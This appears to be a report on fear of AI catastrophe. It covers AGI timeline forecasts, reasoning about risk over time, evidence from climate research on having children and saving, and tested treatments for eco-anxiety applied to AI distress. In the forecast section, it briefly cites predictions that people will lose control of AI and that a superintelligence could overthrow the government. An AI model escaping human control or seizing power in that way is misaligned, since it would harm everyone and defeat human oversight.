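How long people expect to wait depends on whose forecast they read. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May poll about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats strong professionals (the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047.

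The panel may have been too cautious. Its median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the poll closed.

More recent forecasts by individuals mostly predict earlier dates. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind within months, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Two weeks later he hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert, at about 20% before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*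 (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a forecast with an even earlier date.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
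| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One-in-three chance within a year, without a slowdown |

All of these dates are for what AI will be able to do, not for a catastrophe. Kokotajlo said in the debate that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He expects people to lose control of AI by then unless the companies slow down substantially. A frightened reader who treats 2027 as the year of extinction goes beyond what Kokotajlo predicted.

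### The same risk over five years and over 80

Suppose that Leah and Sam are both 16 and think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Leah's 10% covers the next 80 years, and Sam's covers the next five. If the risk is the same every year, Leah's yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/80), or about 0.13%, and Sam's is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1%.

| | Leah (80 years) | Sam (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 0.13% | 2.1% |
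| Chance in the next five years | 0.7% | 10% |
| Average loss, if each would otherwise live 80 more years and the catastrophe killed everyone | About 4 years | About 8 years |

Sam's risk this year is 16 times Leah's, but on average he would lose only about twice as many years of life. The choice of forecast matters far more for Leah's grandfather, who expects to live ten more years. His chance of seeing the catastrophe is 1.3% under Leah's forecast and 10% under Sam's.

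Sam and Leah may need to cope differently. Sam might manage five years of intense campaigning, but Leah would probably burn out if she tried to keep that up for a lifetime. Both might benefit from setting their own safe periods, for instance by reading AI news only on Saturdays. The shock experiments suggest that people find it a relief to know when they can relax, although nobody has tested this with fear of AI. Sam and Leah would lose little by waiting for the news, since neither could do much with an earlier warning.

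### When a predicted date passes

If two years go by without a catastrophe and Sam learns nothing else, his remaining risk falls to about 6%. After five years it should be zero. Leah's risk would still be 9.4% after five years, so she has to find a way to live with it.

Sam's fear will end on schedule only if he keeps the original date. If he decides every year that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next five years, he will never feel any safer. After 20 years without a catastrophe, he will have lived through what was, by his own estimates, a 34% chance of one.

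Forecasters revise their predicted dates for AGI, often for good reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that forecasts generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, moved the dates slightly earlier once more. Someone who followed every revision could have felt relieved in 2025 and frightened again a few months later, even though nothing in their own life had changed.

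When a forecast date passes without catastrophe, that is stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against a modest one. Suppose Sam trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives a 70% chance of catastrophe by a certain date while the second gives 1%. If the date passes safely, his trust in the first should fall from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.495), or about 23%. If the first had said 10%, it should fall only to 48%, because both forecasters expected the date to pass safely. If a forecast assumed no regulation and governments did regulate, the safe date would not show that the forecast was wrong.

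After a 2018 United Nations report called for deep cuts in emissions by 2030, many headlines said the world had 12 years to save the planet. If 2030 passes without those cuts, further warming will still be worth preventing. Campaigners can set a new target without having been wrong about the danger.

Sam could be relieved when his date passes, or embarrassed, especially if he has told his friends. He might also conclude that every warning about AI was false, which would be a mistake if the danger had only been delayed. If he wrote down in advance what he would conclude from five quiet years, he could find it harder to move the date without noticing. Researchers could learn more by asking frightened people now which year they fear most, and interviewing them again after that year has passed.

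## Having children and planning for the future

Anyone who expects a catastrophe has reason to rethink plans that are worthwhile only if life carries on, such as raising a child, training for a career or saving for a pension. Climate researchers have mostly studied the decision whether to have children. Many young people say that climate change makes them hesitate, but studies that followed people for years provide only weak evidence that environmental concern leads to fewer births.

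### How many young people hesitate

In the ten-country survey of 2021, Hickman and colleagues asked whether climate change made people think "I am hesitant to have children". Overall, 39% said yes, 57% said no and the rest preferred not to say.

| Country | Hesitant to have children | "The future is frightening" |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48% | 86% |
| Philippines | 47% | 92% |
| Finland | 42% | 56% |
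| Portugal | 37% | 81% |
| US | 36% | 68% |
| Nigeria | 23% | 70% |

The countries where more people were frightened of the future were not always those where more people hesitated to have children. Finns were the least likely of the ten nationalities to find the future frightening, yet they were more likely than the Portuguese to hesitate. Nigerians were slightly more likely than Americans to be frightened but much less likely to hesitate. Attitudes to family life probably explain some of this, since it may be easier to imagine having no children in a country where many adults have none.

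The average participant was about 21, and a yes could come from a woman who had given up a firm plan to have three children or from a 16-year-old who had barely thought about it. The researchers also did not ask whether money or the lack of a partner contributed to people's hesitation.

### Fear for the child, carbon and politics

People who hesitate to have children because of climate change give several reasons. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) describes a 2020 survey by Schneider-Mayerson and Leong of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45. Of these, 96% were very or extremely concerned about the wellbeing of the children they had or might have in a changed climate, and about 60% about the carbon footprint of having a child. With 96% this concerned, the respondents were clearly not typical Americans, so the survey is better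 evidence of why climate-concerned people hesitate than of how many do.

Fear for the child is also the main theme of *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada*, a small interview study. Six of seven women aged 18 to 25 said climate change had affected or might affect their decision about having children, and for two it was the only reason they would not have them. One of the two blamed "the dire future that I'm predicting". She might change her mind if governments around the world passed and enforced new climate policies.

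The footprint argument rests on very large estimates of the emissions that come from having a child. Powdthavee and colleagues cite one estimate that each child adds about 9,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide to an American woman's "carbon legacy", or 5.7 times her own lifetime emissions. They cite another that having one fewer child saves about 58.6 tonnes a year, compared with 2.4 for living without a car. In *Maybe Baby* (Oliver, 2026), the writer Craig Oliver objects that such figures assume the world will never cut its emissions. If it does cut them, a child born now will be responsible for far less.

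A third motive is political. Schneider-Mayerson concluded from the same American survey that some people treat decisions about children as a form of environmental action, much as others treat voting or protest. The Canadian woman's reasoning also depends on what governments do, but she wants to protect a child from danger rather than to put pressure on politicians.

### Whether hesitant people have fewer children

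*From conception to care*, a systematic review of 59 studies on climate and reproductive rights, finds that people who worry about the future of the environment tend to want fewer children and are more likely to intend to have none. Much of the evidence is European, and only one of the 33 studies bearing on the right to have children came from Africa. Findings from representative samples are also mixed, according to the Population Council's *Dimensions of environmental attitudes and general fertility ideals*.

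Intentions can predict behaviour well. Population Europe, a network of demographic research centres, reports that climate concern was associated with an intention to have no children in Finland, Estonia and, more weakly, Sweden. It adds that choosing not to have children predicts later childlessness almost perfectly. But a settled choice is much stronger than the hesitation that Hickman and colleagues measured, and a 20-year-old who hesitates has many years to decide.

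Powdthavee and colleagues tracked actual births among 1,972 childless British adults over six years, during which about 24% had a first child. People whose habits were one standard deviation greener were 2.5 percentage points less likely to have one. They also claim that someone unconcerned about green behaviour is about 50% more likely to have a child than a committed environmentalist, but this compares people two standard deviations below and above the average, and only 58 of the 1,972 were that far from it. Married people were about 23 percentage points more likely to have a child, so marriage was a far better predictor than green habits.

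Opinions about climate change, including the belief that a major environmental disaster was coming soon, had no clear link with births. This counts against fear for the child as the explanation, because frightened people should have had fewer children regardless of their environmental habits. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers controlled for optimism about the future, which may have removed part of the effect of fear. The habits are also hard to interpret, because they included cycling, sharing cars and taking public transport, and a couple planning a baby might buy a car first.

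Six years is too short to tell people who never have children from people who have them later. *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) uses German data from 1984 to 2020. Among 833 people followed to about age 40, those who had been very concerned about the environment in their teens and early twenties were about as likely as others to have become parents. In a larger group of 6,730, very concerned people had first children at a rate about 7% lower than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

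The exception was people born between 1965 and 1969. In this group, the rate was 23% lower for the very concerned. They grew up with acid rain, the Chernobyl disaster and the rise of the Green Party, which may have given environmental concern more influence over their lives. But Peters and colleagues compared four age groups and found a clear difference in only one. The survey question was about protecting the environment in general, and the youngest participants were only 20 to 30 when the data ended, so the study cannot show whether today's hesitant students will have fewer children.

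*Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment* (Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother, 2025) used two Swedish surveys, of 8,027 and 683 people. Environmental concern influenced people's views about childbearing, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it affected their decisions. People who reported limiting their childbearing for environmental reasons tended to be younger and single. Some may have been giving an environmental reason for a choice they had not yet had to make.

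Cardus' *Climate and the Crib* (2023), from a Canadian think tank, similarly suggests that people who have already postponed having children for other reasons may use climate worry to justify the delay. In its data, women were likely to have fewer children than they wanted whether or not they worried about the climate. Oliver has noticed in conversation that people who call the future too risky sometimes turn out to be worried about money or about repeating an unhappy childhood.

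Money affects people's plans to have children. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which young, educated, climate-concerned people worried about their potential children's future but ranked climate change well below family income as an influence on their plans. They also cite a review which found that rising unemployment makes people put off having children but rarely changes how many they eventually have.

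### Which of these reasons apply to AI

Fear for the child's life carries over from climate change to AI. Parents worried about the climate usually imagine their child growing old among heatwaves and shortages, while parents with AI doom distress may imagine their child dying before adulthood. Anyone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk over the next decade must think a baby born today has at least a one-in-ten chance of dying by about age ten.

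Whether this is a reason to have no children depends on values as well as probabilities. Some people think it wrong to create a life that may end so early, while others think eight happy years are worth having and would say the same about a child at risk of a fatal inherited disease. Prospective parents also have to consider what happens if there is no catastrophe. Many people who take the danger seriously believe that advanced AI could instead cure diseases and make everyone much richer, a hope with little parallel in climate change. The same forecast can therefore include both a child who dies young and a child who lives unusually well.

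Concern about a child's carbon footprint does not carry over to AI, because having a baby does not make an AI catastrophe more likely. The nearest equivalent is a concern about time, raised by a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024*, who points out that parents who work on AI safety have less time for that work. This applies to very few people, and even they might work better over a long career if they had the family they wanted.

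The political motive is weak too. Refusing to have children as a protest would put little direct pressure on AI companies, and any effect on society would take decades to appear, which is too late for someone who expects a catastrophe within five years.

Two studies of other worries give mixed evidence on whether fear of AI would reduce births. Peters and colleagues cite research by Ivanova and Balbo in which people who thought the next generation would be worse off than the present one were less likely to become parents. This worry is closer to fear of AI than those in most climate research, since it concerns the future in general. Powdthavee and colleagues, however, describe a study of about 300 young British adults that treated climate change as an existential risk and found no clear link between beliefs about climate change and plans for children.

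### What people worried about AI have said

There appears to be no large survey of whether AI makes people hesitant to have children, so the evidence is anecdotal. The anecdotes show that some people think about the question, but not how many do or what they usually decide.

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) gives an anecdote about Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three who studies AI's effects on jobs. She read the extinction warnings that September while walking home from her children's school, and stopped in the street a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. She knew the subject professionally, but "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

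In an anecdote from November 2026, Oliver describes a couple who told him they would be perfectly happy never to have grandchildren, and would understand if their children thought it cruel to bring a baby into such an uncertain world. Their reasons included AI, war, pandemics, climate change and the price of housing. Nobody in the anecdote had changed a plan because of AI, and with so many other reasons, the couple might have felt the same without it.

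People on forums about AI risk have described firmer decisions. One forecaster wrote that they had not had a second child because they had come to expect advanced AI much sooner. Another person, who had worked in AI safety for years and was among the most pessimistic about it, was expecting a baby. A parent of four in the LessWrong discussion said they would not decide against children because of AI. These anecdotes mostly predate the warnings of 2026, and people who post about such a decision may have thought about it far more than most parents. Still, they show that people who expect disaster can make opposite choices about having children.

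### School, savings and pensions

The expected date of catastrophe matters more to decisions about education and saving in the case of AI than it does in most climate research. A student who expects extinction by 2031 may wonder why they should revise for exams, whereas one who fears climate change still expects to need a job in 2045 and may even choose a career because of that fear. There seems to be no good evidence on how many people have left education or stopped saving because they expect an AI catastrophe.

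Fear of catastrophe is also easy to confuse with fear about work. A teenager may drop a translation course because AI translates well, without expecting a catastrophe. *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay by a parent who expects great changes within their children's lifetimes, considers both catastrophe and changes to work. The parent notes that in 1750 it would have been premature to stop teaching children to make shoes by hand, because factories took a long time to arrive. They do not want to be someone who "fails to prepare my children for the fairly normal future ahead of them". The essay also mentions a friend's parents, who asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child.

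A 25-year-old who pays £200 a month into a pension that grows by 4% a year after inflation would have about £228,000 at 65. If she started five years later because she feared a catastrophe, she would have about £177,000. She could still reach £228,000 by paying about £258 a month from the age of 30.

The pause would gain her only £12,000 to spend while she was young, even if the catastrophe came. Even if she thought there was a 10% chance of one in those five years, she would still have a 90% chance of reaching 30 with a pension to build. If she found full saving pointless, halving her payments for a while would be a reasonable compromise. Emptying her savings or borrowing heavily would be much riskier, because she might spend decades repaying the debt.

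### Which decisions are hard to undo

The table compares what each decision costs if the feared catastrophe never comes and if it comes within about five years.

| Decision | Cost if there is no catastrophe | Cost if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | None that comes from the forecast | A child dies young |
| Waiting five years for a child, from age 25 | Usually small | The parents never have those years with a child |
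| Waiting five years for a child, from age 38 | Possibly the only chance of a biological child | The same |
| Leaving school at 16 | Lower earnings, or a late return to study | Little, apart from lost friends and interests |
| Staying at school | None | Time the student might have preferred to spend otherwise |
| Stopping pension payments for five years | A smaller pension or higher payments later | None |

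Having a child is the only decision in the table that nobody can reverse. Most women can reverse a decision not to have one until around their early forties, so age matters at least as much as the forecast. A woman of 25 who waits to see what happens with AI gives up little, but a woman of 38 who does the same may lose the chance to have a child before she has decided.

Repeated short delays can also leave a couple childless. If they decide at 33 to wait two years until the danger is clearer, and do the same at 35, 37 and 39, they will be 41 without ever having chosen not to have children. New forecasts could easily lead them to do this, since the predicted dates keep moving. They could avoid it by agreeing now on an age at which they will decide whether to have children, whatever the forecasts are by then.

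People should consider how likely they think catastrophe is when deciding how much to give up. Sam, who puts the chance of catastrophe in the next five years at 10%, expects to be alive at 21 and would be unwise to leave school. Someone who puts it at 90% has a stronger case for spending those years differently, but would have to live with the consequences if they were wrong. Before making an irreversible choice, they could ask whether they would still make it if their estimate fell by half, as estimates of AI risk sometimes do within a year.

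## Treatments and support groups tested for climate distress

Therapists and volunteers offer many kinds of help to people whose fear of climate change disrupts their lives, but researchers have tested few of these in randomised trials. Of the three trials with results described here, one found a benefit, one found no effect and one found an increase in eco-anxiety. No one appears to have tested any treatment on people distressed about AI catastrophe.

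### What happens in the main interventions

A climate café is a small, informal meeting where people talk about how climate change makes them feel, often over tea and cake. A facilitator usually steers the conversation away from debates about facts or policy. The main aim is to make people less isolated, but some cafés also encourage action. *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian version in which participants shared ways of coping and often went on to discuss what they could do together.

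The Good Grief Network, an American non-profit, runs groups that work through ten steps, from accepting how serious the situation is to putting effort into something meaningful. The version for teenagers includes journaling, meditation in nature and imagining a better future together. It tries to reduce isolation and change how people respond to what they believe.

The American activist Joanna Macy developed the Work That Reconnects from workshops she began in the late 1970s, when many participants despaired about nuclear war. A group moves through four stages: gratitude, pain for the world, seeing the situation in a new way, and deciding what to do. In one exercise, people sit in a circle and take turns picking up an object and speaking about the feeling it represents: a stone for fear, dead leaves for sorrow, a stick for anger or an empty bowl for emptiness. The main aim is to overcome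 inaction, because Macy believed that people who suppress despair also lose the energy to act.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A therapist may help a patient test a frightening belief, or change a habit that keeps the fear going, such as avoiding any reminder of it.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) tries to reduce a thought's control over a person, without addressing whether the thought is true. Williams and Samuel (2024), in *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress*, suggest using cognitive defusion on thoughts such as "it's too late". The patient learns to notice the thought as something passing through the mind that they need not obey. They then choose actions that fit their values, even if the distress remains.

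### Three randomised trials

| Programme | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and philosophical discussion, seven weeks | 87 children aged 9 to 12 in Quebec | Waiting list | No effect on eco-anxiety or coping |
| Climate messages for four weeks and a field trip | 86 girls aged 15 and 16 in Ireland | Usual lessons | Eco-anxiety rose by 7.2 points (out of 39) relative to the comparison group |
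| Internet-based CBT, eight weeks | 60 adults aged 23 to 73, in a Swedish programme | Waiting list | Climate distress lower by 0.79 standard deviations |

The Quebec trial appears in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, published in April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned two classes to weekly sessions and two to a waiting list. Each session combined 30 minutes of art, such as drawing the planet as it might look in 50 years, with a 20-minute discussion of a theme such as responsibility, or hope and despair. The researchers hoped the children would use more meaning-focused coping, avoid the subject less and become less anxious.

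The children's average score for meaning-focused coping was 3.63 out of 5 both before and after the sessions. Their eco-anxiety fell from 0.73 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, but it also fell from 0.66 to 0.52 in the classes still waiting for the sessions. Without those classes for comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the sessions with cutting eco-anxiety by a fifth. The weather may explain part of the fall, because the children first answered the questions in February, during a record mild spell that melted the snow and may have prompted adults to talk about climate change.

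The trial could have missed a modest benefit because it was small, the scores were already so low that they had little room to fall, and children from different classes may have talked to one another about the sessions. But eco-anxiety fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so the results don't suggest a benefit that a larger trial might confirm. The researchers were encouraged that discussing climate change did not seem to make the children more anxious.

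The Irish programme made its participants more anxious. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025), half the girls received weekly messages about climate change and climate action, then an invitation to a half-day trip to the River Shannon to plant trees, help restore the river and spend quiet time in the forest. Their average score on the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale rose by 5.5 points, while the other girls' score fell by 1.7. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *An intervention to reduce eco-anxiety and increase climate engagement in TY students*, shows that the researchers had expected the programme to reduce eco-anxiety.

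Glynn and colleagues think the rise may be useful, because the girls also scored higher on a test of their understanding of climate change and their motivation to act on it. Anxious feelings, rumination and anxiety about personal impact increased, but problems such as poor sleep did not rise significantly more than in the comparison group. The girls were ordinary pupils with fairly low eco-anxiety, so the trial does not show how the programme would affect people who were already very distressed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that nature and practical action will calm everyone.

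The best evidence of benefit comes from Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023), who tested an internet-based CBT programme called ClimateCope. Participants worked through texts and exercises chosen to suit their problems, and a therapist sent weekly written feedback. After eight weeks, they had less climate distress than people on the waiting list, less depression (by 0.87 standard deviations), less stress (0.76) and a better quality of life (0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical treated participant had less climate distress than roughly 79% of people on the waiting list.

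Each group had only 30 people, so the true effect on climate distress could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.3 standard deviations. The treatment did not significantly reduce general anxiety or insomnia, or change how much people did for the environment. The last result is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that calmer people will stop acting.

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list may also make it look more effective than it is. *Therapist-Supported Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Stress, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms*, a review of trials with women who had recently given birth, found that effects on stress tended to be larger when the comparison group was on a waiting list than when it received usual care. People may find waiting stressful.

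The climate content may not have been essential. *Internet-delivered cognitive behavioral interventions to reduce elevated stress* combined 14 comparisons of similar programmes for ordinary stress and found an average effect of 0.78, almost the same as ClimateCope's effect on stress. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a trial with 52 people, also found moderate to large effects. This is encouraging for distress about AI because it suggests that standard methods can help people distressed by a real threat.

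### What participants say about the programmes

People can like a programme that does not reduce their distress. When the Quebec researchers first tried their sessions with one class, the pupils and their teacher thought the sessions had helped. In Ireland, one girl said the programme "made me feel better like I am doing my part to save the world", although average eco-anxiety in her group had risen by more than two-thirds. She may have felt both more hopeful and more anxious. Only four girls from the group gave interviews, and they may have been its most enthusiastic members.

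The evidence for support groups consists almost entirely of accounts like these. Bhupati and colleagues reviewed 11 nature-based and community programmes for young people, and ten of the studies relied on interviews, discussions or written reflections. Their review aimed to focus on programmes that had shown signs of working, so it may have missed some that failed. The climate café study interviewed seven people, and the Good Grief Network evaluated its own programme for teenagers.

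There appears to be no randomised trial of climate cafés, the Good Grief Network or the Work That Reconnects as treatments for climate distress. Participants often said they felt less alone, which is good evidence that they valued the company, but it does not show that their distress fell more than it would have without these groups.

Other reviews found similar gaps. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* covered help for disaster survivors as well as for people distressed by climate change in general. Only seven of its 16 academic studies reported how well the intervention worked. Cosh, Bartik and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, describe a planned pilot of a programme for rural children who have lived through natural hazards, but report no results yet.

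Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) has good evidence for other kinds of anxiety and depression, but the case for using it with climate distress is still mostly theoretical. In *Existential anxiety, psychological flexibility, and deep resilience to climate crises*, Weems, Poleacovsch and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 771 people in which climate concern was more closely linked to distress among those whose negative thoughts and feelings more rigidly governed their behaviour. This fits the theory behind ACT but does not show that the therapy would help. In *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues (2025) set out plans for a trial of CliMACT, a phone-based programme that combines ACT with self-compassion exercises. They planned to compare it with usual care among 50 people aged 14 to 25. The ISRCTN registry lists a further trial, *Efficacy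 of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion*.

### Questioning a fear that may be realistic

If a man with panic attacks believes that a racing heart means he is about to die, his therapist can ask him to run up the stairs and see what happens. Nobody can test a forecast about the climate in 2080 this way, and some frightening forecasts may be right. Dietz's *In the Developing Field of Climate Psychology, 'Eco-Anxiety' Is a Rational Response* reports that some therapists find it is not enough to show patients that they are "catastrophizing", because the effects of climate change could be catastrophic.

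A therapist who disputes a real danger may lose the patient's trust. But accepting everything the patient says may reinforce a false belief, such as that scientists expect humanity to die out by 2050.

She can avoid both by separating the forecast from the patient's conclusions about it and the time they spend thinking about it. "The sea will flood my town by 2100" may be accurate, but it does not follow that "nothing I do this year matters", and spending three hours a night on either thought does not protect the town. *From eco-affective narrowing to agency* similarly distinguishes legitimate distress from a narrowing of attention that impairs people's lives.

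A study of therapy patients gives some support to working on rumination and catastrophising about the climate. Gebhardt, Beckord and colleagues (2025), in *Higher levels of eco-distress in psychotherapy out-patients with depressive and anxious symptoms*, surveyed 203 people in Germany and found that those who often did either were more distressed about the environment. Of the 79 who answered again five months later, those whose depression or anxiety had changed showed no matching change in environmental distress. Treating a patient's depression may therefore not be enough to relieve their fear for the climate, though with so few people the study could have missed a link.

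ClimateCope's material deliberately did not question the reality or size of the climate crisis, according to Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*. They interviewed nine participants, most of whom said that they felt much the same about climate change but handled the feelings better. One no longer had "this sort of doomsday panic" but was still worried. The interviewer had helped create the programme and had worked as one of its therapists, which may have made participants reluctant to criticise it. Some still complained that the pace was too fast, or that they wanted to talk to someone rather than exchange messages.

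A programme for distress about AI could not copy this approach unchanged, because treating a high chance of catastrophe as settled would take sides in a dispute among experts. It would be more honest to tell patients that experts disagree and that the programme can help them whoever is right.

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Eco-Apocalypse* goes much further than ClimateCope, drawing on ACT and end-of-life care to help people accept what it calls their "most likely imminent end". Accepting mortality may help anyone, but a therapist who took this approach with a client who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% would be asking them to prepare for something they did not expect to happen.

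### A session about an AI forecast

Suppose Marta, who is 24, tells her therapist she is 99% sure AI will kill everyone by the end of 2028. She reads forecasts until two in the morning and has stopped seeing her friends.

The therapist could tell Marta that this is not going to happen, but does not know that it is true. The reassurance might make Marta feel better that evening, but she may come to need it again after every alarming headline.

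Instead, the therapist asks what would have to happen for Marta's forecast to come true. Marta names three steps and gives her own estimate for each:

1. Companies build AI far more capable than people by the end of 2028 (70%).
2. If they do, people lose control of it in that time (60%).
3. If people lose control, it kills everyone before the end of 2028 (50%).

Together these give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Marta realises that she had been treating forecasts of very capable AI as forecasts of extinction. The therapist has shown her that her certainty does not fit her other beliefs, without telling her what the risk is.

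The 21% may also be wrong. Marta may have left out other ways AI could kill everyone, and splitting a forecast into steps can make the total too low. The therapist should ask about this too, because questioning only the reasons for a high estimate is just reassurance. If Marta had given 99% for every step, the total would have been 97%, and her forecast would at least have been consistent. The therapist could then ask what evidence would change her mind, but should not promise her a lower number.

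A 21% chance of dying within a few years is still terrifying, so most of the therapist's work remains. The therapist and Marta might agree that she will not read forecasts after nine in the evening and will see a friend on Saturday. Both steps would make sense whether the risk was 2% or 97%. The treatment would have worked if she slept better after a month, even if she still put the risk at 21%.

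### Which methods carry over to AI

| Intervention | What it mainly tries to change | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Climate cafés | Isolation | Well, because people can share a fear without agreeing on the odds |
| Good Grief Network | Isolation and the response to the belief | Fairly well, if the first step no longer assumes how serious the danger is |
| Work That Reconnects | Inaction | Fairly well, though people have less to do at the end |
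| CBT | The belief or the response to it | Well for sleep, checking and avoidance, less well for the forecast itself |
| ACT | The response to the belief | Well, because it does not depend on whether the belief is true |
| Nature-based programmes | Distress and separation from nature | Poorly, apart from exercise, rest and company |
| Cutting one's own carbon emissions | Inaction and guilt | Hardly at all |

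These judgements are based on how the methods work, not on trials. The Work That Reconnects has an advantage because it grew partly out of fear of nuclear war, which, like an AI catastrophe, could be sudden and total.

A peer group for people who fear AI could also increase their distress. If everyone else expects catastrophe within three years, a newcomer who came for company may leave thinking it more likely than before. A facilitator could reduce this risk by asking people to talk about their week rather than when they expect catastrophe, and by welcoming people with different views.

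ACT may need some adjustment too. Williams and Samuel hope that defusion will free people to act on climate change, but for many people with distress about AI doom, the thought "there's nothing I can do" is nearly true of the risk itself. They may need to look for valued actions in other parts of their lives, such as caring for a parent or finishing a degree.

*A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* (Baudon and Jachens, 2021) includes taking action and connecting with nature among its five main themes. Planting trees does a little to limit climate change but nothing about AI. A walk in the woods may still help someone frightened of AI to relax, as it might help someone worried about money.

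### Jo's proposals for AI anxiety

Jo recommends several of the same methods for AI anxiety, including CBT, ACT and stronger relationships. Most of Jo's examples concern work. In one, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" learns to think that AI may automate some tasks but their judgement still matters. Jo also suggests meaning-centred therapy, which helps people find worth outside their jobs. This could help an illustrator who has lost clients to AI, but it does not address the fear that everyone will die.

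Some of the proposals could backfire with people distressed about AI catastrophe. Jo suggests that anxious people gradually start using AI tools, beginning with easy tasks such as summarising a document. This is sensible for someone who is afraid of the software, but a person who fears extinction may already use it every day and may find each improvement more frightening. Jo also wants patients to learn to see AI as one of many tools they can understand and manage. Experts disagree about whether people will be able to understand and manage more advanced systems, so a therapist who taught this as fact would be reassuring patients with a disputed claim.

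Jo's advice on reading habits applies much more directly. It includes choosing a few reliable sources, limiting time spent checking for news and avoiding repeated searches before bed. The literature graduate from the forum could try this without first deciding which expert to believe. Jo's version of defusion would also work unchanged, with "everyone will die by 2028" becoming "I am having the thought that everyone will die by 2028".

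Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, likewise recommend ACT for adolescents, along with narrative therapy, which helps people retell their life stories. But the dread they describe is mainly about feeling replaceable or without purpose, and they report no trial. Jo acknowledges that few studies have tested treatments even for AI anxiety in the broad sense. A therapist treating someone like Marta therefore has to borrow from treatments for other fears, and should check every few weeks whether the patient is sleeping better and seeing friends again.
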